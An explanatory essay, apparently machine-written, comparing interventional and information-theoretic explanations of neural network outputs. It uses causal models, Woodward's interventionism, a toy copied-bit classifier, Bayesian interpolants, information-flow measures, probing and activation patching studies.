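# Interventional and Informational Explanations of a Machine Learning Model's Output

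## What is the difference between explaining by intervention and explaining by information?

A machine learning model computes an output from an input using a rule learned from data. For example, it might compute a risk score from a loan applicant's finances or guess the next word from a stretch of text. In a neural network, the rule is a long series of small numerical steps arranged in layers, and anyone who has the network's weights can work through every step. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab find it somewhat paradoxical that networks are closed, deterministic systems whose causal relations we know completely, yet we cannot learn from working through the arithmetic whether a model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

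In an interventional explanation, the researcher changes a variable, which may be an input or a value inside the network, and reports what happens to the output. In an informational explanation, the researcher reports, without changing anything, which variables would help an observer predict the output. Causes tend to be good predictors of their effects, so the two kinds of explanation often pick out the same variables. But they can also disagree completely, even in a network with only two inputs and two internal units.

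### Causal models and the do-operator

The framework of causal models comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define a causal model as having four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model is about; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from some of the other variables; and a probability distribution over U. Once the values of U are set, the functions determine the values of V, so all the chance in the model comes from U.

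An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after the intervention sets X to x in every case, whereas P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two dice, whose sum X is evidence about their difference Y but has no influence on it. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. An observer who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Now suppose that someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The difference still depends only on the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

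In their medical example, the two probabilities support opposite conclusions about the drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients, and nobody else, show a certain symptom, and physicians give a drug to 90% of the patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. Among patients who take the drug, only the resistant ones survive, and all of them do. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. Yet when physicians choose whom to treat, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't, which makes the drug look good. The 74% is the share of resistant patients among those treated.

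### Mutual information

The usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. In words, it is the uncertainty about Y before observing X, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, in bits and on average. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. If X always reveals how the coin landed, I(X;Y) = 1; if X and Y are independent, I(X;Y) = 0.

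The formula for mutual information uses only the joint distribution P(x, y), which someone would record by observing without intervening, so it contains no do-operator. The formula is also symmetric, meaning that X carries exactly as much information about Y as Y does about X. Causal influence has a direction, so if the causal arrow runs from X to Y, intervening on Y does not change X, as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*.

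Mutual information can list variables that have no influence, and it can also miss variables that do. In a counterexample from Bareinboim and colleagues, two fair coins are tossed for each patient, who takes a treatment only if the coins agree. The patient recovers if the first coin lands heads, or if the first lands tails, the second lands heads and the patient is treated. Without intervention, the second route to recovery never occurs, because patients whose coins disagree aren't treated. Treatment and recovery are therefore independent, and the mutual information between them is zero. Yet treating everyone raises the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

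### What counts as an intervention

Pearl's do-operator is a piece of bookkeeping: cross out one equation, write in another. Philosophers have wanted to know what sort of event in the world would correspond to it. The most developed answer is the interventionism of James Woodward, who worked part of it out with Christopher Hitchcock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists their conditions for a process I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

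1. I is the only cause of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Each condition rules out a way that an experiment can mislead. A doctor who hands out an inert pill may speed recovery through the placebo effect, which breaks the second condition because the recovery comes from being given a pill rather than from the substance in it. A barometer illustrates the third condition. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the weather, so low readings are associated with storms. If an experimenter turns the dial by hand, this association should vanish. But it won't vanish if the experimenter first checks the air pressure and sets the dial to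 match, even though the dial now moves only by the experimenter's free choice.

Critics have long called theories of this type circular, since "intervention" is itself a causal word. Woodward accepts that the account does not reduce causation to anything else. The conditions for an intervention require causal knowledge, but not knowledge of whether X causes Y, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. The complaint has even less force for neural networks, because an engineer specified the connections and can look up which unit feeds which.

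Woodward builds a theory of explanation on the same base. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, explaining why a quantity E has its value requires the actual value of another quantity C and a generalization E = f(C) that stays true under at least some interventions on C. Together, these must show how E would have differed had C been different, and so answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long charged wire partly because the same law gives the field that a loop or a flat sheet would have had. The wire's color doesn't help explain the field, since repainting the wire would not change it. Similarly, a man's use of birth-control pills doesn't explain why he doesn't become pregnant, however regularly the two go together.

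Generalizations differ in the range of interventions under which they continue to hold, which Woodward calls their invariance. Hooke's law, for example, describes a spring correctly until someone stretches the spring too far. A generalization relating C to E that holds under no interventions on C explains nothing about E, even if nobody has ever observed an exception to it.

### Pearl's ladder

Pearl's "ladder of causation" sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers. The bottom layer, association, covers questions such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. The middle layer, intervention, covers questions such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. The top layer, counterfactuals, covers questions about a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. In the drug example, a top-layer question is what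 share of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues compute about 2% from the full causal model. No trial could measure that number directly, because those patients have already died.

The same group proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which says that for almost every causal model, knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer every question at the layers above it. For the two lower layers, this is true of every causal model, because there is always another model that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Causal inference from observations can still work, but it requires some further knowledge of how the system works.

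Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to research on the internals of language models, using refusal as their example. If a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the values its internal units take), can predict whether the model will refuse a request, the researcher may claim that refusal is decodable at that layer of the network, but not that the model computes it there or anywhere else in particular. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim an effect under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. A counterfactual claim is about what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defenses.

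Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems right for claims about human concepts inside a network, because nobody knows in advance which change of activations corresponds to a change in a concept such as perceived harmfulness. It is too pessimistic for claims about a particular unit. A doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently, but a researcher can run a deterministic network again on the same prompt, overwrite one activation, and see what the output would have been.

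### A classifier is a causal model too

These ideas apply almost directly to a trained network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a small example in which the first hidden layer is a function of the input, the second hidden layer is a function of the first, and the output is a function of the second. These functions are the rules of a causal model. The input is the background variable and the only source of chance, so the same input and intervention always produce the same output. Setting a unit to zero is an intervention, and so is replacing its value in one run with its value from another.

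*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also treats a language model, one with 7 billion parameters, as a causal model, stating that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The paper cautions that this does not mean the network has learned a causal model of whatever its data describe.

A classifier that handles facts about the world involves two causal systems, and their arrows may point in opposite directions. A disease causes a symptom in a patient, but in a diagnostic classifier the entry for the symptom causes the output "disease". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the two systems by giving each feature two variables, one for the true property of the object and one for the number entered into the algorithm. Ordinarily the number copies the property. An intervention on the input breaks that link by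 changing the number while leaving the object and all its properties unchanged. To work out the effect, one needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not how income, age and health affect one another in the world.

Sometimes, though, the person asking cares about the world. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) join a causal model of loan applicants to a separate network that scores them. In their example, an applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, with no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network puts the risk of default at 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. There are two ways to work out what the network would have predicted if the applicant's income had not been high. One is to overwrite only the income entry, so that the network receives a modest income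 with high expenses. The other is to change income in the causal model, where high income led to the high expenses, so that the network receives a modest income with lower expenses.

Both are interventions, but on different systems, and they can yield different explanations. In a case study on the US food-assistance program SNAP, Strobel and colleagues found that ignoring the dependencies among features more than doubled the median number of causes their method reported, and that 14.9% of those causes were spurious according to the causal model of households they had assumed. If some arrows in that model are wrong, the 14.9% figure is wrong too, whereas the rules inside the network can be looked up.

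### The copied-bit classifier

The example network has two inputs. X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 equals X1 in 90% of cases. Two hidden units, H1 and H2, each copy X1, and nothing in the network uses X2. The output is Y = 1·H1 + 0·H2, so Y equals H1.

X1 is a fair coin and Y always equals it, so an observer who has read none of the variables has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. H2 also always equals X1, so reading H2 removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information I(H2;Y) is 1 bit. Reading X2 leaves a 10% chance of guessing Y wrong. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so I(X2;Y) is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

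If we set X2 to 1 and let the coin flip determine X1, H1 still copies X1, and Y still equals 1 with probability 1/2. Setting H2 to 1 doesn't change Y either, because the weight from H2 to Y is zero.

| Variable | Bits about Y | Chance of Y = 1 after observing a 1 | Chance of Y = 1 after setting it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| H1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

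The same holds for individual runs. Given the input X1 = 1, X2 = 1, the network outputs 1. If we rerun it with H2 forced to 0, the output is still 1, but if we force H1 to 0 instead, the output becomes 0. "Y equals H2" is true of every run without an intervention, but it has no invariance under interventions on H2. It therefore fails to explain Y, just as a man's taking birth-control pills fails to explain why he doesn't become pregnant.

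Woodward's conditions matter even in this toy example. If an experimenter overwrites H2 on each run with the current value of X1, H2 and Y will agree every time. This is like setting the barometer to match the air pressure. If the experimenter zeroes the whole hidden layer, Y changes, but only because H1 is also set to zero.

A defender of informational explanation could reasonably reply that we should measure what a variable adds once the others are known. This conditional measure correctly reduces X2's score from 0.53 bits to zero, because X2 adds nothing about Y given X1. But H1 and H2 each add nothing given the other, so the measure gives them the same score even though only H1 affects the output. No other statistic computed from the variables' values can separate them either, because moving the weight of 1 from H1 to H2 produces a second network in which only H2 affects the output, yet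 every variable takes the same values as before on every input. This second network is the observational twin that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem guarantees. Telling the two networks apart requires intervening or reading the weights, which amounts to reading the causal model's rules directly. Reading the weights is easy with four variables, but Millière and Buckner doubt that it helps much in a large language model, where a complete mathematical description would be correct but useless as an explanation of any particular behavior.

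Idle variables like these appear in other examples too. Janzing and colleagues use nearly the same function, in which the output equals X1 and a second input always matches X1. They show that one way of computing Shapley values (scores that divide an output among the inputs) gives credit to the input that the function ignores. The Stanford AI Lab describes a network that adds three numbers and may contain a hidden unit with no causal role. Researchers would discover such a unit because intervening on it never changes the output. This kind of test is part of causal abstraction, a method that checks a simple model of a network by intervening on both the model and the network.

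The information in H2 is still real, and someone who wants to forecast the classifier's output without intervening on it can read H2 and be right every time. X2 is a less reliable guide, because its 0.53 bits depend on the population of inputs as well as on the network. If X2 came to agree with X1 only half the time, its information about Y would drop to zero, and if it always agreed, it would rise to a full bit. In both cases the weights would be unchanged, and setting X2 would still have no effect on Y.

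## What does an explanation by a chain of information consist of?

In the copied-bit classifier, someone who reads H2 can predict the output perfectly, even though H2 has no effect on it. Informational explanations of larger networks rely on the same kind of prediction. These predictions often form a chain, in which some fact about the hidden units is certain or very likely given the input, and the output is certain or very likely given that fact.

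### Bayesian interpolants

*Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (McMillan, 2020) builds such chains by adapting a tool from logic, the Craig interpolant. Suppose that a statement A implies a statement B. A Craig interpolant is a statement that follows from A, implies B, and mentions only things that A and B both mention. For example, "it is raining and it is Tuesday" implies "it is raining or the sprinkler is on", and the interpolant is "it is raining". The interpolant explains why A implies B by leaving out whatever doesn't matter, such as the day of the week.

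In the statistical version, A says that the network received a particular input and B says that it gave a particular output. The researcher chooses a degree of certainty α and a set of variables between input and output, usually the units of one hidden layer. A Bayesian interpolant is a fact I about those variables such that

P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α.

(I on its own denotes a fact, while I(X;Y) still denotes mutual information.) McMillan gives the example of an image that a network labels as a 7. The interpolant is the condition that unit 42 of the second layer is at most 0.2 and unit 76 is at least 3.5. The image meets this condition, and the network outputs 7 for 95% of all images that meet it, so the interpolant's precision, P(B | I), is 95%. Its recall, P(I | B), is the share of the network's 7s that meet the condition. Recall can be fairly low, since the aim is to explain one output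 rather than every 7.

When A describes a single image, P(I | A) is either 0 or 1 because the network is deterministic. The condition on P(I | A) then requires only that the fact I be true of the image, and P(B | I) is the only statistical part of the explanation.

McMillan's search algorithm builds the fact out of bounds on single units, such as "unit 76 is at least 3.5". For every unit, it computes the tightest lower and upper bounds that each hold for the image in question and for at least a share γ of the images with the same output. It picks the one with the highest precision across all units. If that precision is below α, the algorithm sets aside the images that violate the bound, multiplies γ by a constant slightly below 1, and looks for another bound. It stops when the precision reaches α or the list of bounds reaches a maximum length. In one of McMillan's small examples, the first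 bound has a precision of 5/7 and a recall of 5/6, and adding a second bound raises the precision to 1 but lowers the recall to 4/6.

McMillan tried the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images. The network's third layer has 4,732 units, each of which depends on a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. With α set to 0.98, explaining why the network had labeled an image as a 7 took 3.2 bounds on average, so about three of the 4,732 units were enough to predict the output with 98% precision. The average recall was 12%. Results were similar across 1,000 images of all ten digits, with precision measured on images the search had not used.

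### From pixels to hidden units to output

A bound on a hidden unit doesn't mean much to a human reader. Some of the units in McMillan's interpolants looked like edge or line detectors but were applied to dark regions of the image. McMillan therefore ran the search a second time, looking for a fact about the 16 pixels in each unit's patch that would predict each bound on that unit. These pixel facts complete a chain from the image to a few pixels, then to a few hidden units, and then to the output.

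These pixel facts are much easier to read. For a 7, they typically require bright pixels at the upper right corner, where the two strokes meet, and dark pixels above and to the left of the strokes. McMillan suggests trying to draw some other digit that passes through the bright points and avoids the dark ones. Anyone can check an interpolant because it is a prediction about other images, which is an advantage over some popular methods that score each pixel's influence on the output. In McMillan's comparison, two of those methods gave a positive or negative score to nearly every pixel of the digit, and it is hard to say what observation would prove such a picture wrong.

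The pixel facts used an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels. McMillan expected a precision of about 0.98⁴, or 92%, assuming that errors at different links were independent. The measured precision was 99.6% on 40,000 images held out from the search. McMillan attributes the difference to correlations between pixels, which make the pixel facts imply stricter bounds on the hidden units than the ones they were meant to predict.

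However, the 99.6% average precision covers only 49% of the 1,000 pixel facts. The other 51% were true of none of the 40,000 images, so their precision was undefined. Those facts may be little more than descriptions of the images they came from. Recall was also low, averaging 0.005, so a pixel fact covered on average about one in 200 of the images with the same output.

McMillan writes that "a Bayesian interpolant is a statistical explanation, not a causal explanation". The units it mentions might correlate with the output but have no connection to it. In the copied-bit classifier, when X1 is 1, "H1 = 1" and "H2 = 1" are both perfect interpolants, each with a precision and a recall of 1, so the search algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. The input can affect the output only through the hidden layer, but not necessarily through any particular unit there.

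McMillan sees no problem here for someone who wants to know whether to trust an output, and not how the network arrived at it. That seems right as long as future inputs resemble past ones. It seems wrong for another use McMillan proposes, which is to judge a decision fair if we can predict it well from variables we consider reasonable grounds for it. Suppose that a lender's network uses only ethnicity, and that ethnicity closely tracks income among the applicants. Income would then predict the network's decisions very well, so the explanation would look acceptable.

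### The gap in the chain

High conditional probabilities don't chain the way logical implications do, where A implies B if A implies I and I implies B. Suppose that a fact I is true of 100 images, of which the network labels 95 as a 7 and five as a 1. Let B be the output 7, and let A be the fact that the input is one of the five. Then P(I | A) = 1 and P(B | I) = 0.95, so both links are as strong as an interpolant with α = 0.95 requires, yet P(B | A) = 0.

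McMillan calls the method "naive" because of the assumption it takes to close this gap. In general,

P(B | A) ≥ P(I | A) × P(B | I and A).

The last factor equals P(B | I) only if A provides no further information about B once we know I. In that case, two links of 0.95 guarantee that P(B | A) is at least 0.90. Without that assumption, P(B | A) could be as low as 0.

In the MNIST experiments, the gap can't produce a false prediction, because B is defined as the output the network gave for that image. But the gap limits how much the interpolant explains. The fact I is also true of the five images labeled 1, so something else must account for the difference between them and the other 95.

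### The data-processing inequality

The missing assumption does hold when the middle of the chain is the complete state of a layer, as opposed to a fact about three of its units. If a network computes its output from a layer and from nothing else, then anyone who knows all the activations in that layer can learn nothing more about the output by looking at the input. Three variables X, Z and Y form a Markov chain, written X → Z → Y, if Y is independent of X given Z. For any such chain, the data-processing inequality states that

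I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

The information that Z and Y together carry about X is I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z). The second term is zero because Y is independent of X given Z, so the total is I(X;Z). The same total also equals I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y), which is at least I(X;Y), so I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Y).

So processing can destroy information about X but never create it. If M is a property of the input, such as a document's topic, no layer can carry more information about M than the layer before it.

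Following mutual information through a network is an awkward way to explain it, because the raw input always has the most information about the answer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version. Likewise, a code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number carries as much information about grammar as a language model's activations do. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to extract an answer, and extracting answers is most of what a network does.

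Usable information measures how much better a chosen family of functions, such as linear probes, can predict a property after seeing the activations. Computation can increase usable information. Hewitt and colleagues used this measure to study where RoBERTa, a language model, keeps information about parts of speech. When they compared a probe on each layer with a probe on the model's initial word vectors, the information seemed to fade in the later layers. When they gave the probe both the word vectors and a layer's activations, they found that the information the layers add to the word vectors lasts much deeper into the network.

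Usable information better indicates what a later layer could easily use, but like any other observational statistic, it can't distinguish H1 from H2.

### M-information flow

The data-processing inequality applies to whole layers, but an explanation should name the units or connections that carry the information. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) set out to define what it means for a connection to carry information. Their application is neuroscience, where a researcher might want to follow information about a picture through a subject's brain. They model the brain as a set of nodes that send values to one another at successive time steps, and call the variable being followed the message, M. They deliberately use only quantities that an observer can calculate without intervening. Their basic requirement is that if no connection carries information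 about M at one time step, none may carry any later.

The values on two connections can together determine a message M even when neither value alone gives any information about it. Let M and Z be independent fair coins, scored 0 or 1. One connection carries M ⊕ Z, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and another carries Z. Whatever M is, M ⊕ Z equals 1 half the time, so I(M; M ⊕ Z) = 0. Z is also independent of M, so I(M; Z) = 0. Yet a node that receives both values can recover M exactly, because (M ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z = M. The obvious definition, that a connection carries information about M if its value X satisfies I(M; X) > 0, therefore fails, because it implies that neither connection carries information about M even though the node recovers the whole bit from them.

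The information becomes visible once we condition on the other connection: I(M; M ⊕ Z | Z) = 1. Conditioning on one other connection isn't always enough, since someone could scramble M with two coins instead of one and send all three values separately. Conditioning on every other connection can be too much. If two connections carry M ⊕ Z and two carry Z, each of the four is redundant given the rest, and all the conditional measures are zero. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that a connection with value X has M-information flow if there is some subset S of the other connections at that moment, possibly empty, for which

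I(M; X | S) > 0.

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, apply this to the units of an artificial neural network. They measure the flow at a unit by the largest value of the conditional information over all subsets S in its layer.

The definition does more than meet the basic requirement. Venkatesh and colleagues proved that whenever the values a node sends out depend on M, an unbroken path of connections, each with M-information flow, leads from the input to that node. This is the best formal version of the idea that an explanation can trace information through a system from start to finish.

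However, the definition oddly assigns flow to the connection that carries Z, although Z is pure noise that no node computed from M. Venkatesh and colleagues call the node that sends Z an orphan, because information about M flows out of it but not into it. They defend the result by arguing that M ⊕ Z and Z are statistically interchangeable, since swapping them leaves their joint distribution with M unchanged. Any observational measure that assigns flow to M ⊕ Z must therefore also assign it to Z. Assigning flow to Z is not absurd, because overwriting Z on its way to the receiving node would garble the message. But an experimenter who flipped M would find that it influences M ⊕ Z and not Z.

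In the copied-bit classifier, H1 and H2 each have a flow of 1 bit when X1 is the message, so a flow doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. However, Venkatesh and colleagues found the flows a useful guide in experiments where they removed connections.

### Causation as the transmission of information

Some philosophers think that information is much more closely tied to causation than these examples suggest. Illari (2010), in *Why Theories of Causality Need Production*, starts from the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between causation as dependence and causation as production. Dependence, or difference-making, concerns whether an effect E would change if its cause C did, and Woodward's interventionism is a theory of this kind. Production concerns how C brings E about through some link between them.

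Causal dependence and connection by a continuous process don't always occur together. In one example, Billy and Suzy throw stones at a bottle, and Billy's stone shatters it just before Suzy's arrives. The bottle would have shattered without Billy's throw, so the shattering doesn't depend on it, yet nearly everyone agrees that his throw was the cause. In another example, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy, in an escort fighter, shoots down the planes that would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy, but no continuous process connects him to it.

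Earlier theories of production relied on physics. Wesley Salmon first proposed that a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. For example, a dent in a moving car travels with the car, but a mark made on its shadow doesn't last. Salmon later adopted Phil Dowe's view that causal processes transmit conserved quantities such as energy or momentum. Illari objects that this view does little to explain a claim like "smoking causes cancer", since cancer researchers aren't concerned with momentum. The view also doesn't easily account for absences. If a bus never comes, its absence can make someone late without transmitting any energy to them.

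John Collier's theory of causation uses information in place of energy. In it, C is causally connected to E if a channel between them preserves some of the information in the earlier state. The information that reaches E must be the same item that was in C, not just a matching one. A channel is a series of parts, each related to the next by rules that let someone infer the state of one from the state of the other. In a flashlight, for instance, a channel runs from the switch to the bulb through the battery and the case.

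Scientists routinely reject a proposed cause because nothing could link it to the effect. Illari argues that a theory of links accounts for this practice, while theories of difference-making leave it out. For example, one event cannot cause another if a signal between them would have to travel faster than light, and a proposed chemical pathway is ruled out if it needs more energy than the cell has. Neither restriction follows merely from the idea that an effect depends on its cause. A theory of links can include both, because each science can discover what its own channels permit.

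A chain of information also accounts for absences better, because information can cross a physical gap. If Billy promises to meet Suzy for lunch unless he phones by noon, and he doesn't phone, she knows to go. Biology has many such cases. A cell stops making the enzyme that digests lactose when no lactose is present, and a bullet through the heart kills by stopping the supply of oxygen.

In *Information channels and biomarkers of disease*, Illari and Russo (2016) apply the account to research that connects pollution to illness through biomarkers, the measurable traces that an exposure or a disease leaves in the body. In *Causality in cancer research*, Vineis, Illari and Russo (2017) explain why this field needs more than difference-making. Measuring molecules between an exposure and a cancer gives researchers more and finer correlations, but doesn't by itself show that one thing led to the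 next. They want researchers to trace a continuous signal, using what is known about biological mechanisms to decide where to look. Salmon imagined introducing a mark, but they look for marks that are already there, because most cancer research is observational.

This is clearly similar to how a researcher follows a piece of information through the layers of a network. But Vineis and colleagues make a more modest claim than Collier. They place information transmission "at the level of epistemology, not of ontology", meaning it describes how scientists piece a causal link together, not what the link is made of. They also ask for evidence of difference-making alongside it. In their example of red meat and colon cancer, the case combined the higher risk among meat eaters with the discovery that harmful compounds form in the gut.

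### The interventionist reply

Illari offers an account of production, not a complete theory of causation, and she agrees that theories like Woodward's are better at identifying which properties of a cause are relevant. People who want an explanation of a network's output mostly want to know which properties are relevant, since nobody doubts that the input and the output are linked.

Interventionists also have an answer to the case of the two stone-throwers. Suzy's stone did not touch the bottle before it broke. If we hold that fact fixed, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw.

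It is also difficult to tell when information has been transmitted. Wheeler (2018), in *How to Find Productive Causes in Big Data*, is sympathetic to the account but finds it too abstract for scientists to use as it stands. He also doubts that we can always track the identity of what is transmitted. When Billy and Suzy push a car uphill together, we can measure how much momentum each contributes, but we cannot say which part of the car's momentum is Suzy's. Wheeler suggests requiring only that the amount of information stay the same.

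The copied-bit classifier shows why the identity of the information matters. H1, H2 and Y hold equal bits, so comparing amounts of information can't show whether Y got its bit from H1 or H2. Inferring one state from another can't show this either, because Y can be inferred from H2 without error. Collier could insist that the bit in Y is the same item as the bit in H1 and only a duplicate of the one in H2. He would be right, but the grounds would again be the weights or an intervention. Salmon's original test, making a dent and seeing whether it persists, was also an intervention.

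In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville make a similar criticism of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who used information theory to study signaling among animals and cells. Skyrms wrote of information flowing through these networks, but his formula measures only how much information a signal carries. They argue that we have to treat the network as causal to capture flow. A signal helps to explain why a signaling system evolved only if it makes a difference to what the animals do, which requires more than carrying information about their behavior.

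The effects of interventions can still be measured in bits. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) uses information theory within Woodward's framework to measure how finely a cause controls its effect, as a volume dial gives finer control than an on-off switch. The result depends on a probability distribution over the states of the cause, which the researcher has to specify. In the copied-bit classifier, an experimenter could set a hidden unit by tossing a fair coin and then measure how much information the toss provides about Y, which is one bit for H1 and zero for H2.

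## Can a state carry information about the output without affecting it?

In the copied-bit classifier, unit H2 carries information about the output without affecting it, but only because someone chose the weights to make it so. A trained network's weights aren't chosen by hand, so we need experiments to find out whether it has units like H2.

The opposite can happen too, and Venkatesh and colleagues give a counterexample in each direction. Suppose the message M is a protected attribute, such as an applicant's sex, and an engineer wants to make the output depend less on M by deleting units. In one network, a unit is strongly correlated with M, but all its outgoing weights are zero, as with H2, so deleting it doesn't change the output. In another network, a unit G carries no information about M, yet deleting it changes how much the output depends on M, because G works as a gate.

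Suppose M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and G is 0 or −2 with equal probability, independently of M. The output is M + G or 0, whichever is larger. When G is 0, the output equals M, and when G is −2, the output is 0 whatever M is. The output therefore carries about 0.31 bits about M. If the engineer deletes G, which fixes it at 0, the output always equals M and carries a full bit. The deletion more than triples the information the output carries about the applicant's sex. G carries about 0.31 bits about the output but none about M, so an engineer who looked only for information about M would miss G.

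### What a probe's accuracy shows

To train a probe, a researcher runs a model on many labeled inputs, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a simple function that predicts the label from h. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes w·h + b and predicts yes if the result is positive. The researcher adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimize the probe's mistakes on one set of examples, then measures its accuracy on another. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the procedure doesn't depend on whether or how later layers use h.

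High accuracy therefore supports only the conclusion that a function of this kind can decode the property from this layer. Even this conclusion requires care, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models. A probe for parts of speech may instead be detecting how common each word is, since the two are correlated. A powerful probe may also succeed by memorizing its examples. To check for memorization, researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's success may have little to do with the property. Low accuracy doesn't show that the property is absent, because the probe may be too simple to decode it.

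A probe can pass all these checks even when the property is useless to the network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from the resulting networks about as well as from networks trained on the same number of ordinary examples. For one network design, the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

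Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training set. They also tried a task that only required comparing the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the inserted letter well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

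A model can also fail to use information it needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a language model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Even without an intervention, it is clear that the decodable answer did not determine the output, though it may still have made the right answer more likely.

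### Removing what a probe finds

The obvious way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove the property and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe and deleted from each activation the part that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w.

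That probe can't predict the property from h′, but a new probe may be able to, using a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on h′, removed its direction too, and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts words.

A probe of BERT's internal states was 85% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe was 92% accurate at identifying parts of speech, but removing that information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict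 how much removing a property would reduce word prediction accuracy.

These experiments intervened just before BERT's final step, so earlier layers might still use phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The method is also less informative for properties with many labels. To remove the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random dimensions also lowered it to 12%, so there was little accuracy left to compare.

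### A vision transformer that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both information without an effect and an effect with little decodable information in a network that counts objects. The network, a vision transformer, divides an image into square patches and keeps a separate activation, called a token, for each patch. A summary token gathers information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from this token after the last of 12 layers. Tokens exchange information through attention, which gives each token a weighted mixture of the others. Huang and Chang trained the network to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes.

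They tested for effects with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. In their main example, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. In the early layers, copying the rectangle's token into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is unsurprising, since it amounts to adding an object. In the middle layers, copying the square's token had the same effect. The square was already in both images, so its token from the two-object run evidently carried information about the rest of the image.

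Linear probes gave a very different impression of where the count was.

| Layers | Reading the count from object tokens | Patching object tokens | Reading the count from the summary token | Patching the summary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poor | Adds or removes an object | Poor | No change in the answer |
| Middle | Improving but imprecise | Moves the answer toward the other image's count | Above 90% | No change in the answer |
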